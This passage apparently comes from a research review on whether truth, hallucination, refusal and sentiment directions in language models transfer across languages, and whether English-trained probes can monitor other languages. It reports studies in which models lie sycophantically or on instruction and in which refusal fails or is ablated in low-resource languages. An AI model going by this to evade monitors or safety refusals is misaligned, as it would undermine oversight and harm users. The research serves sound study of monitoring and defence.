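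Erasing the language also doesn't make the concept directions the same across languages. In the earlier worked example, the average activation was (2, 0, 0) in English and (−2, 5, 1) in Swahili. A simplified version of LEACE would remove the direction between these averages, (−4, 5, 1), making the averages equal. But the cosine similarity between the English and Swahili concept directions would go from 0.71 to 0.68. The English direction would also shrink from length 4 to 3.1, because part of it lay along the erased direction.

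## Truth directions in several languages

To say that a model has a truth direction in Arabic can mean any of three things:

1. The model encodes truth in Arabic, so a probe trained on Arabic statements can tell true ones from false ones.
2. A probe trained on English statements can do the same in Arabic.
3. The model uses the information, so its own answers in Arabic depend on whether a statement is true.

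The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. A monitor built in English depends on the second claim, but most experiments test the first or the third.

### Probes trained in each language

Li and colleagues tested the first claim in 2024. They machine-translated Marks and Tegmark's 1,496 city statements into 15 languages and trained a separate logistic probe in each language, holding out a fifth of the statements for testing. The table gives the accuracies for three of their five models.

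| Language | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Russian | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Burmese | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Oriya | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Results for French and Indonesian were close to those for English, while results for most of the low-resource languages were far worse. The result for a language also depends heavily on the model. Hindi was at chance in Qwen-7B but matched Chinese in Gemma-7B.

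Some of the accuracies, such as the 0.39 for Tamil, are probably too low to come from guessing, because a probe that guessed on about 300 test statements would rarely score below 0.44. Memorisation may be one cause, since the same city may appear in a true training statement and a false test statement. The prompt may also have lowered the accuracies, because its instruction was to judge whether each statement was "Positive or Negative", not whether it was true.

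Li and colleagues also compared the directions of the probes. In their main example, a sentiment dataset in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probes had similarities above 0.6 with the English probe in most layers, while the Tamil, Telugu and Oriya probes typically stayed below 0.3. They report the same pattern for truth. However, a probe that performs at chance has learned a mostly arbitrary direction, so its low similarity with the English probe isn't informative.

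*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) used a much more elaborate detector to distinguish correct answers from plausible but false ones (hallucinations). The detector combines statistics from up to 32 layers with the model's next-token probabilities, then feeds them through a neural network and six further classifiers. For Mistral-7B on translated question-and-answer pairs from the HaluEval dataset, its AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic.

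So Mistral-7B's internal states contain some relevant signal even in Amharic, although some of it may not concern truth. In the paper's other dataset, the correct answers are reference answers from TriviaQA and the false ones come from a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, so a detector could partly rely on differences in style. Alvi and colleagues describe their results as transfer across languages, but they don't report a detector trained only on English and tested on the other languages. Their results support the first claim but don't settle the second.

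### An English detector on Arabic answers

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained a hallucination detector in one language and tested it in another. They gave six models 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. GPT-4o labeled each answer as a hallucination or not. They then trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the answering model's internal signals.

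The researchers also used HalluScore, a separate set of questions in Arabic, which allows a change of language to be compared with a change of dataset. The table gives the AUROC on Arabic TruthfulQA for detectors trained on three different sets.

| Model | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA | Trained on Arabic HalluScore | Trained on English TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
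| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

On average, changing the dataset within Arabic lowered the AUROC by about 0.07, and changing the language lowered it by about 0.12, but the results differed by model. SILMA's detector worked on new Arabic questions but failed when it was trained on English, so the change of language seems to be the problem. ALLaM's detector failed in both tests, so there is no reason to attribute its failure to language in particular. In Phi-4-mini, the English detector worked as well as the Arabic one.

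Transfer from Arabic to English was worse. Detectors trained on Arabic averaged 0.58 on English, compared with 0.72 for those trained on English. For Aya, where transfer from English to Arabic had been good, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.57. Alansari and colleagues point out that ALLaM and SILMA, the two models with the weakest transfer from English, are also the two built mainly for Arabic.

These results are only indirect evidence about truth directions. The detector's inputs measure how much the activations and attention change from layer to layer, and the model's confidence in each token. They don't include the direction of an activation, so two languages could have perpendicular truth directions and still show the same amount of change between layers.

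For the tests across languages, the researchers also rescaled each of the detector's inputs separately in English and Arabic so that it had the same distribution in both. They did this because token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic. A simple English monitor wouldn't include this step, and an operator who wanted to add it would need a sample of Arabic answers, as with per-language centring.

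Nyoma's *Rift* probe is closer to a direct test of a linear direction. It transferred perfectly from English to four other languages, but it may have detected the role-play instruction rather than the lie.

### Failures without a change of language

Truth probes often fail on new kinds of text in the language they were trained on. Negation is the best-known example. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly at layer 4 and beyond. On negated versions of the same facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The middle-layer probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

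Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain this reversal with a two-dimensional space. One direction, t, tracks truth regardless of negation. Another, p, also tracks truth but reverses its sign in negated statements. Leaving aside scale, the difference in means is t + p for affirmative statements and t − p for negated ones. If t and p are perpendicular, multiplying these two differences together as in a cosine gives

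(t + p) · (t − p) = |t|² − |p|²

This is negative whenever p is longer than t, and the affirmative direction then ranks false negated statements above true ones. Averaging the two differences removes p and leaves t. The structure is the same as for languages, with t corresponding to the language-general part g, and p and −p to the two language-dependent parts.

Bürger and colleagues tested a linear classifier on 52 more realistic scenarios, in which the model itself lied, and found it 93.8% accurate. The "universal" in their title means that the same structure appears in several models, not several languages. In principle, a direction that is stable under negation in English could reverse in French.

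Negation is not the only problem. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

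- In sycophantic lying, the model gave one answer when asked neutrally, then changed it to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the datasets shared a direction that training on a single dataset didn't find. The same could be true of languages. If an English probe fails in Swahili, a probe trained on both languages might still work in both.

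Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity was a mediocre guide to transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another. Their alternative explained 98%. For probe directions *a* and *b*, it is

*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied in fewer than 100. Two probes may disagree in the thousands of other dimensions without this affecting any text's score, yet the disagreement lowers the ordinary cosine. Low cosines between languages, such as those that Li and colleagues reported, may therefore make transfer look less likely than it is.

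The format of a text also affects how well truth probes transfer. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions for the same statements with and without added context. In four models, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early layers and converged in the middle layers. Anthropic describes earlier evaluations of lie detectors as discouraging, partly because detectors trained on some types of lie didn't generalise to others.

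A drop in a probe's performance from English to Swahili is hard to interpret alone. The experimenter should also measure how much the same probe's performance drops on a new task in English. It also helps to keep the task, the format and the proportion of negated statements the same in both languages.

### From the internal signal to the answer

The third claim concerns the model's own answers. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and Etxaniz (2025) tested models on TruthfulQA in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the gaps were smaller than the researchers had expected. Across languages, the models had less trouble with questions about universal knowledge than with questions that depend on place or time. Answers alone can't show whether a model lacked the information in Basque or had it and failed to use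 it.

Ahmad and colleagues separated these two possibilities. They gave eight chat models (3 to 70 billion parameters) 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. All the claims come from 18 templates for encyclopedic facts, although the paper's abstract mentions fact-checked news. Almost three-quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. Examples are "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" (true) and "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria" (false).

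Each prompt was in the claim's language, but the model always had to answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE. Its score for a claim was the logit of TRUE minus the logit of FALSE. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe in each language and reported its AUROC at the best layer. They fitted everything on 750 claims and tested on the other 750, keeping each claim on the same side of the split in all eight languages.

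The models' answers had an average AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. The probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere. If A is the AUROC of the answers and P that of the probe, the gap between English and language *L* splits exactly into two parts:

A(English) − A(*L*) = [P(English) − P(*L*)] + [(P(*L*) − A(*L*)) − (P(English) − A(English))]

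The first part measures how much less truth a probe can find outside English, and came to 0.026. The second, the read-out part, measures how much further the answers fall short of the probe outside English than in English. The shortfall was 0.086 outside English and 0.066 in English, a difference of 0.021 when calculated from unrounded figures. Even in English, the models didn't use everything a probe could find.

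These averages combine very different models. Applying the formula to each one gives:

| Model | English lead in answers | Encoding part | Read-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
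| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |
| Average | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The odd result for DeepSeek-67B probably comes from an inconsistency in the paper. The model's reported average AUROC of 0.861 outside English matches the results for the individual languages only if Arabic (0.642) is left out. With Arabic included, the average is 0.830. The read-out part of DeepSeek's gap would then be close to zero, and the average gap over all eight models would be about 0.050, split almost evenly between encoding and read-out.

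With either figure, the read-out loss is large only in the two smallest models and almost disappears in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. The most extreme case is Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, while a probe reached 0.871. The probe's AUROC stayed within 0.06 of its English value in every language, so most of the 0.334 drop in the answers' AUROC from English to Arabic must have come from read-out.

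The English answer words may have contributed to this drop, because the model has to switch from Arabic to English to write TRUE or FALSE. A weaker link between Arabic text and the choice of English word would lower the score. A lower overall probability of writing English would not, because it would reduce both logits equally and cancel out. Testing Arabic answer words as well would show how much the switch matters.

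The probe might also be picking up cues in the wording. Ahmad and colleagues ran eleven controls, but none measures a wording-only floor like Garg's for these claims.

DeepSeek's tokeniser at first discarded all non-Latin text, so every Chinese prompt was empty and the AUROC was 0.501. This result could easily have been mistaken for the model not knowing Chinese. With a working tokeniser, the AUROC was 0.855.

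### Rotating activations towards English

To see whether the models could use the unread information, Ahmad and colleagues developed RoSh, short for rotation and shift. It changes the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, in three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation for the language of the prompt.
2. Rotate the result.
3. Add the average English activation.

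The rotation is found by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to rotate one set of points so that it lies as close as possible to a matching set. Let each row of a matrix *A* be the centred activation of an Arabic claim, and the same row of *B* the centred activation of its English translation. We want the matrix *R* that minimises the sum of squared distances between matching rows of *AR* and *B*, subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*. This condition lets *R* rotate or reflect the points but not stretch or flatten them.

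The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). If *A*ᵀ*B* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, the best *R* is *UV*ᵀ, which leaves out the stretch Σ. The calculation needs parallel texts but no truth labels.

The paper illustrates the method with activations of three numbers and a model whose answer depends only on the first number:

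| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic, centred | Arabic, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, true claims score 2 and false claims score −2. In Arabic, true and false claims both score 4 or 6, so the model does no better than chance at telling them apart. The second number, however, separates the Arabic claims perfectly, since it is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones.

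The Arabic average is (5, 5, 0) and the English average is (0, 0, 0). The only nonzero entries of *A*ᵀ*B* are 16, which connects the second Arabic coordinate with the first English one, and −4, which connects the first Arabic coordinate with the second English one. Removing the stretch changes these to 1 and −1, which gives a quarter turn. The rotated Arabic claims then coincide with the English ones.

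The truth direction in this example is (4, 0, 0) in English and (0, 4, 0) in Arabic. Their cosine is zero, so an English probe would also fail on the original Arabic activations. The language-general part is (2, 2, 0), and the language-dependent parts, (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 0), have the same length. A shift alone wouldn't help. After subtracting (5, 5, 0), true Arabic claims get scores of −1 and 1, and so do false ones.

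Real models needed more than one correction. For each language, Ahmad and colleagues chose up to three layers that worked best on the fitting claims, and this choice did use truth labels. RoSh raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859 and closed 75% of the gap. In Arabic, Llama-3B improved from 0.523 to 0.841, but Mistral-7B improved only from 0.585 to 0.674.

The method also raised accuracy on KLAR, another set of factual questions, by an average of 5.6 percentage points for three 8-billion-parameter models tested in Arabic, Dutch, Russian and Chinese.

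### What the rotation implies about the language-dependent part

The researchers also applied the shift and the rotation separately and tried several alternatives:

| Change to the activations | Average AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Linear map free to stretch and flatten | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
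| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

A shift can't change the AUROC of a linear read-out, so the shift's gain of 0.014 must come from later, non-linear layers, which respond differently once the activations lie where English ones usually do. The language offset can therefore affect how well a model uses a concept, even though it cancels out of the concept direction.

The rotation brought a larger gain of 0.024, which suggests that the languages also differ in how their activations are oriented. We would expect this if truth had a sizeable language-dependent part. However, the rotation aligned everything that varied between the claims, including the countries and cities they were about, so some of the gain may have come from aligning this other information. The two separate gains add up to more than the combined gain of 0.033, so their effects overlap.

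The improvement over unchanged activations is better evidence than the comparisons with random and mismatched rotations. Both rotations did serious damage, so almost any harmless change would have beaten them. With only 750 pairs of claims and at least 3,072 dimensions, the freer linear map can fit the pairs closely and still distort new claims.

A rotation preserves length, so it can change the direction of the truth signal but can't make it stronger. It also adds no information about truth to the activation. RoSh therefore couldn't repair the encoding part of the gap. After the correction, answers in other languages were 0.051 below the probe, compared with 0.066 in English. This more efficient read-out made up for part of the weaker encoding and reduced the gap to 0.011.

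Ahmad and colleagues tried to measure the misalignment directly, as the angle between the truth direction at the last layer and the direction that determines the answer. The angle was about 90 degrees in English, where the models answered well, so an angle of nearly 90 degrees doesn't by itself explain their failures in other languages. An earlier version of the paper had attributed those failures to the angle. Even a cosine of 0.05 can separate the groups very well if the truth signal is strong and scores vary little within each group.

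Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate probe in each language, so they didn't test whether an English probe works in Arabic. Applying the English probe to the Arabic activations before and after the rotation would test this. If the rotation aligns the truth directions themselves, it should improve the English probe's accuracy on Arabic as well as the model's answers.

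## Refusal and harmfulness directions in several languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls much of this refusal in English. A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the claim to 14 languages. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

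1. Refusal directions from different languages are nearly parallel.
2. Intervening with one language's direction changes how often the model refuses in the others.
3. So refusal has a common mechanism across languages.

By "safety-aligned", they mean languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

### The evidence for a universal direction

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse by machine-translating English prompts into 13 other languages. The harmful prompts came from three safety test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. In each language, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at many layers and several token positions, then kept the direction with the most influence on refusal. They tested the directions on 572 other harmful prompts per language and used a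 separate model, WildGuard, to classify whether each response complied with the request.

To test whether the directions were parallel, the paper compares each language's refusal direction with the other languages' difference-in-means vectors at every layer. The cosine similarity was highest around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B, close to the layers the directions came from. The paper describes the similarities as consistently high but shows them as heatmaps rather than numbers, so it is hard to tell how close to parallel the directions are.

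The paper also plots the activations in two dimensions, with roughly parallel arrows from the harmless to the harmful prompts. This is weaker evidence because the researchers drew the arrows for illustration, not exactly between the group averages, and a two-dimensional plot can hide large differences in direction. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, but they look identical if we plot only the first two coordinates.

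The evidence for the second premise is stronger. When Wang and colleagues added the English direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations, compliance with harmful requests fell to 0% in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where it fell only from 58% to 28%. The German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one. Removing a direction weakened refusal in other languages when the direction came from a language in which the model reliably refused harmful requests, but had much less effect when it came from a language in which the model rarely refused.

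Wang and colleagues concluded that directions transfer only between safety-aligned languages. They classified languages by how often the model complied with harmful requests before any intervention, not by whether transfer failed, so the restriction is not circular. But the boundary is loose. They highlighted compliance rates above 10%, yet treated Thai as safety-aligned when Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of harmful requests in Thai. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 29% in Korean.

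### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the results for Yoruba might not have held for other low-resource languages. Ivanova therefore translated the dataset into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language, and Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic script.

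Without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The table shows how compliance changed when Ivanova added the English direction, with Wang and colleagues' Yoruba result for comparison. The last column is the fall in compliance as a share of the original rate.

| Language | Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Share removed |
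|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% | 96% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% | 52% |

The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and adding the English direction almost eliminated harmful compliance in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction greatly reduced harmful compliance but left it above 40%. The limited effect in Yoruba is therefore not unique to that language.

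The premise that the directions are parallel had less support. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, and the Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged substantially from it. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used translations that native speakers had corrected and found similarly low cosines with the English direction for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in three models. Of the 12 cosines, 11 were between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

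Oppong and colleagues report all these values at layer 16, so they could have missed directions that align at other layers. Their results are also hard to reconcile with those of Balani and Panda, whose English probe separated harmful from plainly harmless Swahili prompts almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B. A direction perpendicular to the Swahili difference in means gives both groups the same average score, so its AUROC should be near 0.5. The two studies used different layers, probes and prompts. Balani and Panda took their plainly harmless prompts from Alpaca and their harmful ones from AdvBench, which are also sources for PolyRefuse. Prompts from these two sets differ in more than harmfulness, since length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.688.

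The direction that Wang and colleagues found could therefore partly represent the type of request. Request type is unlikely to be the whole explanation in high-resource languages, because when Balani and Panda used prompts with similar wording in both groups, the AUROC of their English probe stayed at 0.96 or higher in French, Spanish and Chinese.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure is so close to its limit that it has little room to change. The model already complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, so an intervention that raises compliance could add at most 8 percentage points. A small rise might mean that the intervention had little effect or that it had little room to work. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the available room:

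(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A rise of 6 points from 92% would give 0.75, while the same rise from English's 4.9% would give only 0.06. The correction also magnifies noise when the baseline is high, so a chance fall of 2 points from 92% would give −0.25.

Adding a refusal direction lowers compliance, which can fall by no more than its original rate, so the raw changes are misleading here too. Compliance fell by 49 points in Tajik and only 23 points in Belarusian, but in Belarusian it could have fallen by at most 24 points. As a share of the original rate, compliance fell by 53% in Tajik and 96% in Belarusian.

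The shares for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba are very close, although the languages belong to three different families and the Yoruba result comes from another model. This could be a coincidence, or it could depend on how strongly the researchers steered the models, since Aziz and colleagues found that more of a harmfulness direction must be added in low-resource languages before refusal peaks.

### What the experiments leave uncertain

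Ivanova tested only one model, and results for the same language can vary a lot between models. Oppong and colleagues found a Swahili cosine of 0.46 in Llama but a slightly negative one in Qwen2.5. Directions that look unrelated in Qwen2.5-14B could align in a model with more Bashkir or Tajik in its training data.

Machine translation is another source of uncertainty. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages, so checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. A poor translation could make a harmful request vague or harmless, and the model's compliance would then look like a safety failure. Translation errors could also lower the cosine similarity between a language's direction and the English one. Wang and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and measured how similar the meaning was to the original.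 The score was 91 for Dutch and 72 for Yoruba, the lowest of the languages they list.

The compliance rates in the table also cover only harmful requests. If a model refuses every request after an intervention, that doesn't show that the direction represents anything about harm. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested both harmful and harmless requests in a small study of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. In Llama-3-8B, pushing along an English direction raised refusal of harmful requests by about 80 percentage points, but the model then refused 98 to 100% of harmless ones. The results were better in Mistral-7B, where refusal of harmful requests in Igala rose by 75 points and the model refused only 6% of harmless ones.

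Faruna also read 128 of the responses. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most apparent refusals were replies that expressed uncertainty about the language. Counting these as refusals will overstate how well the direction transfers.

Faruna reports that the English direction failed in Arabic in every model, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it worked in most languages, including Arabic. The two studies also disagree about how often Qwen2.5-7B refuses harmful Arabic requests without any intervention. Faruna reports that it refused 11%, while Wang and colleagues report that it complied with only 16%, which implies that it refused about 84%. Different prompts or different ways of detecting refusals may account for the gap. Until someone explains the gap, the failure Faruna reports in Arabic is weak evidence against a shared direction.

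### Alignment at another depth

The Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction at earlier ones. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues' method, which compares a direction from one layer with differences in means from every layer. The Bashkir result therefore probably means that the Bashkir difference in means at layers 35 to 40 resembles the English direction from layer 30.

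Whether English and Bashkir count as sharing the direction depends on how it is used. An operator could monitor Bashkir prompts with the English direction by reading them at a later layer, but would need to know each prompt's language and have labelled Bashkir texts to find the right layer. A monitor that reads every language at layer 30 would not benefit from the later alignment.

Steering with the English direction removed 53% of harmful compliance in both Bashkir and Tajik, although its best match is at a later layer in Bashkir. The later match might have made steering work better in Bashkir, because an intervention at layer 30 affects only the layers after it. The depth of the best match therefore doesn't explain how well the English direction steers, at least in these two languages. Adding the direction at each language's own best layer would be a more direct test.

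The results are less puzzling if we distinguish what the two experiments test. Adding the English direction tests how the later layers respond to it, while extracting a Bashkir direction tests what harmful Bashkir prompts themselves add to the activation. The later layers may respond to the English direction whatever the language of the prompt, even though harmful Bashkir prompts barely produce it at layer 30. The second premise can then be partly true in Bashkir even though the first is false at that layer.

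### Recognising harm and refusing

Wang and colleagues explain failures of refusal by how poorly the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which was highest for English in all three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the scores don't match the refusals:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
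| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German, yet the model complies with most harmful requests in Yoruba and almost none in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the high score to compact groups, which can offset a small distance between them. The score depends on the ratio of distances, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but halves the strength of the concept. For example, average distances of 2 within a group and 3 between groups give (3 − 2) / 3 = 0.33, and so do distances of 1 and 1.5. The Yoruba prompts could therefore separate reasonably well and still produce too weak a signal to trigger a refusal.

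Ivanova's scores fit the refusals better. They were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian and below 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. But she measured all five languages at layer 30, and the Bashkir and Tajik prompts might separate better at other layers.

Another possibility is that the model recognises harm in Yoruba but doesn't refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a separate refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the later position, harmful requests that the model went on to answer were grouped with harmless ones, so the activations there reflected whether the model would refuse rather than whether the request was harmful.

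Pushing along either direction could make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which their effects would differ. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

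A reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mostly promote words typical of refusals, and that it is unclear whether models represent the broader idea of declining. This matters in a multilingual model because the words of a refusal depend on the language. Wang and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because their judge would have accepted an English refusal to a Thai request. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together fail to capture refusal in general contexts, as opposed to refusal on safety grounds.

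Wang and colleagues' own directions mix harmfulness and refusal. They compared harmful with harmless prompts but discarded harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, so the two groups differed in both respects. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that, in English, the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers such as 27. The refusal directions of different languages were also most similar at layer 12, so that similarity might come from a shared recognition of harm, a shared tendency to refuse, or both.

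Comparing only harmful prompts would help to separate refusal from harmfulness. Wang and colleagues did this within each of six languages, taking the difference between the average activations of harmful prompts that the model refused and those that it answered. Shifting the activations of the answered prompts towards those of the refused ones restored refusal in at least 75% of cases in every language and model. Comparing these activation differences across languages would test more directly whether refusal has a shared direction.

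In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions in English and five Indian languages from Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for those languages. For harmfulness, they paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, which removes many of the surface differences found between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The English direction was longer (37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages), so harmfulness was a stronger signal in English.

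The researchers found a refusal direction by comparing responses in which the model refused with those in which it complied. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. Yet adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 throughout the response made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, along with 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size changed only about 13% of the harmful cases. Adding the refusal direction rarely caused refusals, though the researchers tried it only a few times.

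In Sarvam-30B, recognition of harm is largely shared across languages, but the steps that turn it into a refusal seem more language-specific. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The experts most closely associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but no more than chance by the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this could explain why refusal fails in one language and not another, but they didn't test it by changing which experts the model uses.

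## Sentiment, emotion, style and grammaticality directions

Safety training may be one reason refusal directions are similar in high-resource languages. Sentiment, emotion, figurative language and grammaticality make a useful comparison because developers rarely train chat models on them as directly as they do on refusal. Some experiments on these concepts read activations and others steer the model. A direction that transfers between languages for one purpose may fail for the other.

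### Sentiment directions from word lists

A sentiment direction separates pleasant from unpleasant text. Most languages have few sentences labelled for sentiment, so Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, used word lists. They took English words that people had rated for pleasantness from 0 to 1 and computed the difference in means between words above 0.8 and words below 0.2. They made one version of the direction from the English words alone and a second from those words pooled with their machine translations into ten more languages.

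They steered three base models, which have had no chat training. Each model continued 1,000 neutral prompts per language twice, once steered towards positive text and once towards negative. A continuation counted as a success if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and an automatic detector identified its language as that of the prompt. The table gives the average success rates (%) with the English direction and then the pooled one.

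| Target languages | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2 / 87.0 | 41.8 / 40.7 | 43.8 / 42.8 |
| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3 / 71.8 | 20.9 / 23.4 | 25.1 / 26.5 |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3 / 41.3 | 5.6 / 5.9 | 7.2 / 6.6 |

Pooling helped most in the middle group. The largest gain was for Basque in Gemma, from 54.7% to 60.7%, and the largest loss was for Chinese in Qwen, from 53.4% to 48.0%. Laurent and colleagues attribute the loss to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, which they think makes its Chinese representations too distinctive for a pooled direction. But the English direction worked better in Chinese than the pooled one did, and distinctive Chinese representations should have hindered it too. The researchers didn't steer with a direction made from Chinese words alone.

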